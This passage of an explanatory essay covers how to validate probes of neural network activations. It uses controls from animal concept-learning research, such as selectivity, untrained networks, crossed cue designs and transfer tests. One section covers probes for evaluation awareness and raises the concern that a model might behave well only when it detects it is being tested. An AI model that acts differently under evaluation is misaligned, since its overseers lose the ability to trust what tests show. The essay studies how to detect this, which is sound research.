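selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results in percent. The control figures for the last two rows follow from the published accuracy and selectivity.

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
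| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two probes do equally well on the real task but differ on the control task. The small neural network could learn almost any list of word labels, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on the real task at 97.2% and lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the control task's meaningless labels right.

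Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised, just as the 830 pictures show that Herrnstein's pigeons could have, but neither proves that memorisation occurred. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the two tasks differ in kind, because "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but always has the same control label. Pure memorisation is therefore the ideal solution only for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring probes by how compactly they allow the labels to be encoded, and reports that this works without the tuning that selectivity requires.

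The method is still in use. Wang and colleagues define decodability as selectivity throughout their study of how concepts develop in language models during training. When a task depends on a pair of neighbouring words, they assign the random labels to pairs.

That adjustment matters because a control task detects memorising only of whatever it randomises. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) illustrates this with probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Selectivity, the difference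 in AUROC between a probe and the second control, was positive for all 50 main probes, with means of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

### What random labels miss

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on photographs of cats and, as a control, trains another on the same photographs with random labels. No photograph appears twice, so any control probe will score about 50% on the held-out photographs, as von Fersen and Delius's pigeons did with new shapes. Selectivity is then the first probe's accuracy minus about 50 points, which adds no information to the accuracy itself. Control tasks help when something in the training set recurs in the test set.

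Random-label controls also don't rule out surface cues. If all the cats sit on carpets, a probe that responds to carpets might reach 100% on the real labels and 50% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 50 points. High selectivity shows only that the probe found something systematic, because random labels break the link with carpets as well as the link with cats. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

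The control task may measure the language model's memory as well as the probe's. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this with a method that gets its labels by prompting the language model instead of attaching a classifier to it. The method reached 74.48% on the random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This would have made it the least selective method in the comparison, but other results in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation starts from the assumption that control accuracy belongs entirely to the probe, which is doubtful because a probe can apply a list of word labels only if the activations allow it to tell the words apart.

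The network may also have memorised the real labels. A language model could store the usual part of speech of each common word without learning in general what makes a word a noun. A probe would easily recover the stored labels but do badly on the random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks can't detect this kind of memorising because the random labels didn't exist when the network was trained.

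The pigeon researchers could more easily tell a learned category from memorised items because they knew roughly what their birds had seen. The pigeons in the 1976 study could see distant trees from their loft, but the only water around was in drinking cups and the occasional mop pail, and they had never met the woman in the photographs. They did as well at recognising her as at recognising water. Few researchers could give such an account of a large model's training data. The nearest equivalent is to test the network on material that cannot have been in its training data, such as invented words or photographs taken after training ended.

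### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the same labels but replaces the trained network with an untrained copy that has random weights. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to the copy's activations. If this probe does equally well, the original probe's success does not depend on what the trained network learned. Pigeon research has no equivalent control because researchers cannot randomly rewire a bird's brain.

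Hewitt and Liang's last table row comes from such a control, though only a partial one, because the random layer received word representations from the trained ELMo. The linear probe reached 96.3% on the random layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang use the selectivity figures to argue that the probes rely on different information in the two layers. The untrained layer makes each word easier to identify, and a word's identity usually indicates its part of speech. Words are harder to identify from the trained layer, so probes on that layer must be using something else. The similar scores therefore need not mean that the second layer has learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

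Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why linear probes do so well on random networks. Each activation in an untrained layer is an arbitrary function of the input, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum of these functions. With enough functions, some weighted sum comes close to almost any smooth target. The proof treats the target as an average over all the random functions the layer could have contained, each suitably weighted. A layer with d activations samples d of these functions, and the mean squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/d. Smoothness matters because a more irregular target needs larger weights, which make the average noisier. In the limit, linear decodability depends only on the layer's width.

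Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a case with two hidden quantities, which they passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then a small neural network. They trained a linear probe to recover the two quantities and scored it by R², the proportion of a target's variance that a prediction accounts for. With an untrained network, R² was near 1 by a width of about 100. Layers in current models are many times wider, although their inputs are also far more complicated than two numbers.

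### Predicting the activations from the concept

To separate the trained from the untrained case, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around. An ordinary probe predicts the factors (positions, say, or colours) from the activations. *Reverse predictivity* measures how well the factors predict the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, z(x) is the list of factors, W and μ give the best linear prediction, and E is an average over inputs. The fraction is the share of the activations' variance that the factors do not explain.

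The two directions can give very different results, as an invented layer with 100 activations shows. Two activations equal the two factors and have a variance of 1 each. The other 98 are unrelated to the factors and have a variance of 4 each. A probe recovers both factors perfectly, but the factors account for only 2 of the 394 units of variance, so R²_rev is about 0.005. No two factors could account for more than 8 units, the variance of the layer's two largest principal components, so R²_rev cannot exceed about 0.02. Kutluozen and colleagues call this limit the ceiling and report what fraction of it the factors reach, which is a quarter in this example.

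In the simulation at a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 whether or not the network had been trained. Reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the two quantities, and 0.99 for one trained with an added penalty on large weights.

The results for real vision models are less clear-cut. The main test used computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 factors. For DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, the forward R² was 0.88, against 0.33 for an untrained copy. Those scores used one fixed probe setting. When the researchers tuned the setting for each network, the untrained copy's score rose to 0.66. Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained one 5%. All six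 transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² than their untrained copies.

Two further diagnostics gave consistent results for DINOv3. The first measures how closely the network's largest directions of variation fit linear functions of the factors, and gave 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. The second trains a probe on one drawing style and tests it on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

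On simpler images, the pattern sometimes reversed. With the dSprites dataset, which shows single plain shapes, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one had 0.09. An untrained network's activations stay close to its input, and in these images the factors account for much of the variation between images. So a high reverse R² does not show that a network has learned anything, and Kutluozen and colleagues treat their diagnostics only as necessary conditions.

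A low value is just as easy to over-interpret. The diagnostics test for what the paper calls a linear world model, which requires the chosen factors to dominate the activations. A claim about a single concept direction requires much less. A network that tracks cats perfectly also has to process everything else in the picture, so "cat" may account for only a small part of the variance in its activations. For a claim about one direction, comparison with an untrained copy of the network is more relevant, provided that the researcher tunes both probes.

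In the same paper, a linear probe on the raw pixels of the drawn scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, recovered the positions with an R² of 0.995, better than any of the networks. Probe studies could use this comparison more often. An untrained copy of the network is a poor substitute for it when the copy loses information that was easy to read from the input.

### What the three controls rule out

A probe that is accurate on held-out items cannot be relying on a lookup table of memorised items, provided the held-out items are new in the relevant respect. New sentences must also contain new words, and new photographs must show new scenes. Random labels are most useful as a control when this condition is not met. If a probe does poorly when each recurring word or position is given a random label, it cannot have got its real score just by memorising a label for each one. If a probe scores much lower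 on an untrained copy of the network, the input and architecture alone were not enough to produce the original score, so training contributed to it.

A probe for cats can pass all three tests and still be responding to the carpets in the photographs. New photographs of cats will show new carpets, the probe will fail on random labels, and a trained network may well represent carpets better than an untrained one. Herrnstein's pigeons could likewise have been responding to something that accompanied the trees. The experimenters tried to make the two sets of slides comparable in every other respect, but could say they had done so only "as far as we could tell".

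## Surface cues that occur with the category

If every cat in the new photographs still sits on a carpet, the experimenter cannot tell a pigeon that recognises cats from one that pecks at carpets. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs pictures that show a cat or a carpet but not both.

### Monkeys, pigeons and pictures of people

In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to sort slides by whether they showed a person. The monkeys also sorted new slides well, which would have counted as evidence for a person concept by the standards of the 1976 pigeon study. But when D'Amato and Van Sant examined the mistakes, the pattern suggested that the monkeys relied on simpler cues, such as patches of red. Bovet and Vauclair (2000) cite the experiment as a warning in *Picture recognition in animals and humans*. The monkeys had used an irrelevant red patch to form their category, so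 their correct choices did not show that they connected the pictures with real people.

Errors can help show whether a monkey is looking for people or for the color red. If most slides with people contain some red and most other slides do not, both strategies will usually lead to the correct choice. Only a monkey that looks for red will wrongly classify a slide that shows a red object with nobody near it.

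Error analysis has two weaknesses. In any dozen misclassified slides, several will probably have something in common, perhaps by chance. And even if red caused the errors, an experimenter cannot tell from them how many correct choices also depended on it. Finding out requires changing the pictures, either by removing the suspected cue or by adding it to pictures where it doesn't belong.

Experimenters at the University of Vienna trained four pigeons on 80 colour photographs, half of them with people. They rewarded two birds for pecking at the pictures with people and two for pecking at the pictures without. All four sorted new colour photographs better than chance. When the experimenters removed the colour from new photographs, the first pair did as well as before, with a ρ of .745 against .729 in colour. The second pair fell from .748 to .571, which was not reliably above chance. So two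 of the birds apparently needed colour, although all four had learned from the same photographs.

The experimenters next cut the photographs into small squares and shuffled them, which destroyed faces and bodies but left the overall colour and brightness unchanged. Most of the birds could still sort familiar photographs when all 256 squares were shuffled, each too small to hold a face, but they did much worse with new photographs. If they had sorted by overall colour or brightness, shuffling should have made little difference to the new photographs either. The birds had apparently remembered tiny patches of the familiar photographs.

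In the last test, the experimenters cut people out of their pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from pictures without people. A bird should treat the result as a picture of a person if it went by the person, and as a picture without one if it remembered the background. Both the person and the background affected all the birds, but the person outweighed the background only for the two that had earned food by pecking at pictures of people. This may be because pictures without people share no feature to look for, so the other two birds had more use for memory. Two birds per group are too few to be sure.

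A preference for simple cues appears in many other bird experiments. Lea and Wills concluded in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations* (2008) that birds rarely if ever use all the dimensions on which stimuli differ, even when using more would make them more accurate. Much of their evidence comes from artificial categories. In one experiment, pigeons sorted drawings of seeds that varied in five ways, such as the shape of the seed and the size of its spots. Each feature predicted food equally well, and a bird had to use all five to sort every drawing correctly. One feature never influenced the pigeons' pecking, although pigeons learned it easily when it was the only cue. In a similar experiment with chickens, background colour quickly came to control the birds' responses, and the other four dimensions had little or no effect.

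The same thing happens with photographs. In a study that Lea and Wills describe, pigeons that learned to tell men's faces from women's relied largely on texture. Exceptions include an experiment in which pigeons came to use all five dimensions of a set of photographs of buildings, though several needed remedial training. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think it is probably typical of pigeons to reduce a category of complex pictures to a few visual features. Huber goes further in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons* and suggests that the birds need no conceptual abilities to sort pictures.

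The algorithm that fits a linear probe weighs all the activations at once, so the probe does not have the birds' difficulty with many dimensions. But nothing in the algorithm favors the category over a cue that occurs with it.

### Crossing the cue with the category

The pasted pictures from Vienna are part of a more general design, in which the experimenter presents all four combinations of cue and category equally often. An invented example shows what this design adds to an ordinary test.

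A researcher has 400 held-out pictures, 200 with a person and 200 without. A red patch appears in 180 of the pictures with people and in 20 of the others. Three probes have learned different rules. The first labels a picture "person" whenever it has a red patch. The second detects people and is right 90% of the time, with or without a red patch. The third labels a picture "person" only when it shows both a person and a red patch. The researcher also prepares a crossed set, with 100 pictures of each of the four combinations. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of pictures that each probe labels "person".

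| | Follows red | Follows people | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and red patch | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Person, no red patch | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Red patch, no person | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the ordinary set (%) | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Accuracy on the crossed set (%) | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| Category effect (points) | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Cue effect (points) | 100 | 0 | 50 |

On the ordinary set, the first two probes are indistinguishable, and the third does best even though it misses every person who appears without red. The probes rank differently on the crossed set.

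The last two rows measure what each probe follows. Let p₁₁ be the percentage of "person" answers when both the category and the cue are present, p₁₀ the percentage with the category alone, p₀₁ with the cue alone, and p₀₀ with neither. Then

category effect = [(p₁₁ − p₀₁) + (p₁₀ − p₀₀)] / 2

cue effect = [(p₁₁ − p₁₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)] / 2.

The category effect is how much adding a person raises the proportion of "person" answers, averaged over pictures with and without red. The cue effect is the same for adding red. When the four groups are equal in size, accuracy is always 50% plus half the category effect. A crossed accuracy of 50% therefore shows that a probe does not follow people, but a probe that guessed at random would also score 50%. Only the cue effect shows that the first probe follows red. (These percentages depend on the probe's threshold. If it is badly placed for the new pictures,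 the researcher can put the average score of each group into the same formulas.)

### Truth directions and the word "not"

In the best-known case, researchers found that probes trained to detect truth had tracked something else. Several groups had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and had reported high accuracy on held-out statements. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) tested two of these methods. One trained small neural networks, rather than linear classifiers, on labelled statements. The other looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation received opposite answers. Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the kind of statement the labelled probes had learned from, changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is not the capital of France", and found that those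 probes did not generalise to the negated statements.

Negated statements help separate truth from a simpler cue, which is whether the parts of a statement belong together. In affirmative statements the two properties coincide, since "Paris" and "capital" belong with "France" but not with "Japan". A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore cannot separate them. Negation reverses the relationship, so "Paris is not the capital of France" is false even though its parts belong together.

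Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found that language models separate true from false statements along two directions instead of one. In simplified form, the activations for a statement are

h = μ + τg + τπp

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, which works the same way for both kinds of statement. The vector p is a second direction that reverses when the statement contains "not". The product τπ is +1 exactly when the statement would be true with the "not" taken out, so p corresponds to the simpler property of belonging together.

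The formula predicts what a probe will do. If a researcher takes the difference of means over affirmative statements only, the result is w = 2(g + p). The activations of a negated statement are μ + τ(g − p), so their position along w, measured from the average, is

2τ(g − p)·(g + p) = 2τ(|g|² − |p|²).

If g and p have the same length, true and false negated statements get the same score and the probe is at chance. If p is longer, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true. If g is longer, the probe labels them correctly, but with a smaller margin than on affirmative statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements gives w = 2g, because p cancels out. So in this account, the models already had a general truth direction, and the training data had mixed it with p.

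Later work suggests that whether truth probes fail on negation depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao and colleagues found that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. They also found that probes trained on simple statements could generalise to logically transformed ones. Researchers therefore need to check for this failure in each new model.

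A probe can pass the negation test and still track a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example "believed by most Westerners". Inserting "not" into a statement usually reverses both its truth and whether most Westerners believe it, so the test can't distinguish the two properties. Distinguishing them would require true statements that most Westerners reject and false ones that they accept. How a truth probe behaves when a model deliberately says something false is a separate question, because the setting changes as well as the cue.

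### Evaluation-awareness probes and prompt format

Some language models can distinguish test prompts from those of real users. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests, so several groups have looked for a direction in the activations that tracks being tested. But test questions usually come from benchmarks and have a recognisable format, such as a question followed by four lettered options, while real users mostly write free text.

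Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used all four combinations of purpose (test or user request) and format (benchmark or free text). The tests in benchmark format came from three standard benchmarks, and the free-text requests came from a collection of conversations that users had shared. Devbunova matched these two sets in length. Another language model produced the user requests in benchmark format by rewriting requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The free-text tests were the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark on conversational reasoning.

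Devbunova trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. She trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and free-text requests, as in most earlier work, and the paired probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as a test at one of the later layers. The last two rows give the results of the formulas above for these figures.

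| | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, free text | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| User request, free text | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of being a test (points) | 2 | 96 |
| Effect of format (points) | 97 | 3 |

The standard probe's accuracy is 51% when the four groups are weighted equally. Its near-perfect accuracy on the prompts it was built for came almost entirely from format. Results are similar at the other layers Devbunova reports. When the other language model rewrote the user requests in a formal academic tone but left them as free text, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to layout rather than formality.

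Some of the rewritten requests contained filled-in answers, which real benchmark questions lack, and these might have misled the probe. As a control, Devbunova removed the answers. The share of multiple-choice rewrites labelled as tests unexpectedly rose from between 55 and 70% to about 94%, so the answers had been hiding part of the effect.

The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, and Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. A probe that labels every such line as a test may have learned only what lines from that dataset look like. The paper also reports both probes' results on 920 prompts from two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test models' safety. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. These prompts might pass for real misuse, but a direction that tracked being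 tested should have picked out at least some of them. The paired probe's success therefore shows only that a linear classifier can separate the four groups as labelled.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports the same weakness in a widely used set of 400 prompts for scoring such probes. The test prompts are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words, without using any language model's activations, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, and "write" and "message" indicated a user. Researchers can run this quick check before any probing to find out whether a high score on the set would be weak evidence about the network.

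Noël also varied the cue in the training prompts. Each direction was the difference of means between prompts that announced a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and put them around identical tasks, which gave 36 pairs of wordings and one direction per pair in each model. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. If each direction had tracked being tested, changing the wording should have mattered much less.

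The choice of wording could even reverse the relationship between a model's size and its score. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher on such probes. Across four sizes of one model family, Noël found correlations between score and size ranging from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wordings used.

These results make it harder to rely on careful matching alone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording that indicates a test or ordinary use, so the paper argues that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching rules out length and topic as cues, but Noël's directions still depended heavily on the words of the announcement even though the tasks were identical. To show that a direction tracks being tested,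 a researcher would need many different announcements, and preferably some prompts that reveal a test without announcing it.

### How much of an image probe's accuracy comes from the background

Evaluation prompts might be an unusually bad case. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, for 148 ordinary objects such as horses, cars and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

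Their first experiment resembles D'Amato and Van Sant's analysis of errors. They collected 50 pictures without horses that the horse probe had wrongly labelled "horse", and trained a second probe to separate these from other pictures without horses. On a test with real horses and the other objects, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

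Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of a standard probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. The 74% shows that a probe can score well without any examples of its concept, but the similarity is weaker evidence because the procedure partly guarantees it. The researchers chose false alarms that scored high along the first direction, so a probe trained to detect them will tend to find a similar direction, whatever that direction represents. Some of the false alarms for "horse" may also be cows, which share not only pastures with horses but also legs and fur.

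In the second experiment, the researchers changed the cue directly by replacing the background of each test picture with a random picture that did not contain the object. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell less, from 72.8% to 60.7%, for another kind of probe that was trained with outlines showing where the object was and used the same weights at every position in the image. Choosing between the two kinds by their accuracy on ordinary pictures would therefore have favored the one that depended more on background.

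The drop in accuracy may overstate the role of background. Cut-and-paste pictures look unnatural, and the network may recognise the objects in them less well. Even a direction that tracked horses perfectly in ordinary pictures would then lose accuracy. As with the invented networks A and B, fitting new probes to the changed pictures would help to show whether the original probes or the network caused the drop.

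Another approach removes the cue before training. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that are identical except for the concept being probed, such as the same street with and without a pedestrian. Linear probes could read the presence of an object from the activations of several small models, but no direction in the activations explicitly encoded which way an object was facing. The street and the weather cannot help a probe, because they are the same in both classes. A probe could still use anything that appears only with the pedestrian, such as the colour of a coat, so the simulated pedestrians also need to differ from one another.

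### Whether every feature counts as a surface cue

One might object that these tests are impossible to pass, since everyone recognises a cat through features such as its ears, its fur or the way it moves. If relying on features ruled out having a concept, neither pigeons nor people would have any concepts, and a probe that relied on a cat's ears would fail for the same reason as one that relied on the carpet in the background.

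The working definition of a concept excludes only performance that a single dispensable surface cue can explain. A cue is dispensable if members of the category can lack it and non-members can have it. Carpet is a dispensable cue for cats, for example, because a cat can sit on a lawn and a carpet can be empty. Most single features of cats are dispensable too, since a cat can hide its ears and a toy can have fur. An animal that uses many such features will still recognize a cat when any one of them is missing, and will not accept a thing that has only one. On a crossed test, it will show a large category effect and a small cue effect for each feature. An animal that uses only one feature will show the opposite pattern for that feature, even if the feature is part of the cat rather than the background.

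The birds in Lea and Wills's review are therefore an intermediate case. A single dimension dominated their choices, but unlike a carpet or a red patch, it was part of the artificial category's definition. The birds had learned something relevant to the category, but not enough to sort by the whole category.

Prompt format is a harder case than carpets because it is real evidence of a test. A person who received a question with four lettered options would also suspect one. The standard probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user requests as tests. It was wrong about their origin, but the language model had only the text and might have drawn the same conclusion. A fairer experiment would include evidence that outweighs the format, such as a student pasting in a multiple-choice question and asking for help with homework due tomorrow. Adding the student's request should lower the probe's score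 if the direction tracks the model's judgment that it is being tested, but should hardly change the score if the direction tracks format.

No comparable excuse applies to truth probes. Whether the parts of a statement belong together is good evidence of its truth only when the statement doesn't contain "not", and the model can read that word in the text.

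## Transfer to unfamiliar kinds of stimulus

Experimenters can vary a cue independently of the category only if they already suspect that the cue matters. A test with an unfamiliar kind of stimulus depends less on such guesses because it changes many cues at once. For example, replacing handwritten digits with raised fingers removes the numeral's curves, its stroke width and the position of the ink.

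### Criteria for a transfer test

In 2007, psychologists who had taught monkeys and pigeons a same/different task published three criteria for deciding whether an animal has learned the concept of sameness. They wrote the criteria for relations and did not discuss neural networks, but the criteria also make sense for a number probe.

- The test items must be new to the animal and unlike the training items. Otherwise the animal may respond to a new item only because it resembles an old one. New and old items should not share a trial either, since the animal might work out the answer from the old one alone.
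- The test items must not recur. Experimenters who have too few new items to avoid repeats should report the first showing separately, or check that performance stays the same across showings.
- The animal must do as well on the test items as on the training items. This is full transfer.

To explain why they insisted on full transfer, the psychologists imagined an animal that is right on 90% of trials with training items and 70% of trials with new ones, where guessing would give 50%. The transfer index expresses such a result as a proportion:

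transfer index = (transfer − chance) / (baseline − chance)

The transfer index is accuracy above chance on the new stimuli divided by accuracy above chance on the training stimuli. If an animal scores 70% on the new stimuli and 90% on the training stimuli, and chance is 50%, the index is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. Full transfer gives 1, and chance performance on the new stimuli gives 0. For the pigeons that named photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, the index is (64 − 25) / (81 − 25), or about 0.70, even though the new photographs were of the same kind as the old.

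An index of 0.5 is hard to interpret because animals could reach it in very different ways. One animal might apply the concept on half of the test trials, with its usual accuracy of 90%, and guess on the others. Another might have no concept and go by resemblance to the training pictures, which gives the right answer 70% of the time. A third might classify half of the new pictures as well as the old ones and be at chance on the rest. Results for individual pictures can help distinguish these cases. If the animal is relying on resemblance, for example, accuracy should be highest for the new pictures that look most like old ones. The psychologists preferred to look for training conditions that produced full transfer, because they thought an animal with the concept should reach it under some conditions.

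### Training on more pictures

They varied the number of different pictures in the training pairs. Training began with eight pictures, which make only 64 pairs, so an animal could memorise the answer to every pair.

Once an animal had learned these, the experimenters ran six test sessions. In each, 90 trials used training pictures and 10 used new pictures, each appearing in only one trial. The experimenters then doubled the training set several times, retraining the animals each time and repeating the test at every size except 16.

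Transfer improved steadily as the sets grew. Rhesus and capuchin monkeys reached full transfer by 128 pictures, and pigeons by 256. A set of 256 pictures makes 65,536 pairs, about 80 times the number of pictures that Cook's pigeons remembered. People's ratings of how similar the new pictures were to the old ones correlated little or not at all with the animals' accuracy. This counts against resemblance as the explanation for transfer, provided that people and pigeons see similarity in roughly the same way.

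Other pigeons kept the original eight pictures throughout and took the tests at the same points in training. They showed no transfer, so neither extra practice nor repeated testing can explain the first group's success. A rhesus monkey under the same conditions improved on the second and third tests and then fell back to chance. An experimenter who stopped at eight pictures would have wrongly concluded that pigeons cannot learn the concept.

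For a probe, the closest equivalent of a larger picture set is probably more regimes. Adding dots and spheres to a number probe's training data would make the shapes of handwritten digits less useful to it, whereas another thousand handwritten digits would only add examples of the same shapes. A researcher could add one regime at a time and compute the transfer index on a regime left out of training.

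### Items that are too familiar or too strange

Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons Have Much Cognitive Behavior in Common With Humans*, describes how a transfer test can mislead. In one of his early experiments, pigeons learned matching-to-sample with red and green and then did fairly well with blue and yellow. They might have learned to match, or they might have treated the new colours like the old ones. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, consider the second explanation correct, because pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green. If so, the new colours were too similar to the old ones to show whether the birds had learned to match.

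The other danger is that new items disrupt performance just by being new. Pigeons are wary of unfamiliar things, and Zentall reports that their matching accuracy usually drops sharply at first. A bird that has the concept could therefore fail the test.

One experiment avoided both problems by using only familiar colours in new combinations. One group of pigeons learned to choose the colour that matched a sample, and another learned to choose the colour that did not. There were four colours, and each sample always came with the same non-matching colour. The experimenters then replaced one of the two alternatives with a familiar colour that the birds had never seen with that sample. In both groups, accuracy fell sharply when the matching colour was replaced and only slightly when the non-matching colour was. The birds trained to choose the non-matching colour were apparently finding the match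 and avoiding it. If they had learned habits such as "after red, peck blue", their accuracy should have fallen most when the blue was replaced.

### Cross-condition generalisation

Neuroscientists who decode information from brain recordings use a similar method. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Each image had one correct action, and for two of the images that action earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the rules for all four images changed without warning, and later they changed back. Nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or "context", was in force. The experiment had eight conditions, one for each combination of image and context.

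To find out whether the neurons represented context, a researcher would ordinarily train a linear decoder (the same thing as a linear probe) on some trials from all eight conditions and test it on other trials from the same eight. Bernardi and colleagues instead measured cross-condition generalisation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the conditions by the variable of interest, here into four for each context.
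2. Set aside some conditions from each group.
3. Train a linear decoder on the remaining conditions to tell the contexts apart.
4. Test it on the conditions set aside.
5. Repeat with every possible choice of training and test conditions, and average the results.
6. Compare the average with what the procedure gives when the conditions lie at random positions in the space of neural activity.

Random positions are the right comparison because ordinary decoding succeeds even with them. With enough neurons, a linear decoder can fit any labelling of eight arbitrary patterns, just as a probe can fit random labels. It can therefore decode all 35 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups of four, most of which are meaningless. But an arbitrary pattern for one condition gives no information about the pattern for another, so a decoder trained on some conditions will perform at chance on the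 rest.

In the recordings from one part of the prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate just after an image appeared, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. In another part, shortly before the image appeared, ordinary decoding was about equally accurate and cross-condition generalisation reached about 80%.

A simulation makes a stronger case for the method because the right answer was known in advance. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Linear decoders recovered all 35 groupings of the digits from the last hidden layer almost perfectly. Only the two groupings that the network had learned to report generalised across conditions significantly better than random positions would.

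The evidence that this geometry matters for behaviour is weaker. On trials that the monkeys got wrong, cross-condition generalisation for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower than on correct trials. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07. That fall was not significant, but its uncertainty was about three times as large as that of the fall in generalisation.

### Two and three in vision models

The digits in that simulation were all handwritten. Sonthalia and colleagues made a harder comparison between visually dissimilar regimes. They studied 46 vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and ten families of concepts: number, age, type of object and seven attributes such as cleanliness.

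Their measure, direction consistency, starts from pairs of pictures. Ideally the two pictures in a pair would differ only in number, but real pictures of two and three fingers also differ in skin, angle and lighting. So the researchers matched each "two" in a regime with a "three" in the same regime, choosing the pairing that made the total distance between activations as small as possible. They subtracted one list of activations from the other to get a difference vector for each pair. The consistency between regimes S and S′ is

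DC(S, S′) = average of cos(Δ, v)

where v is the mean difference vector in S, Δ is the difference vector of a single pair in S′, and the average runs over all pairs in S′. Within one regime, they compared each pair with the mean of the others. As a baseline, they replaced the matched pairs with random pairs of pictures from all the regimes for that concept.

The table shows how often direction consistency was significantly above the baseline, for six of the concepts and overall.

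| Change | Within a regime (%) | Between regimes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Young to old | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6 | 85.5 |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5 | 51.8 |
| Two to three | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8 | 18.3 |
| All ten concepts | 99.1 | 52.2 |

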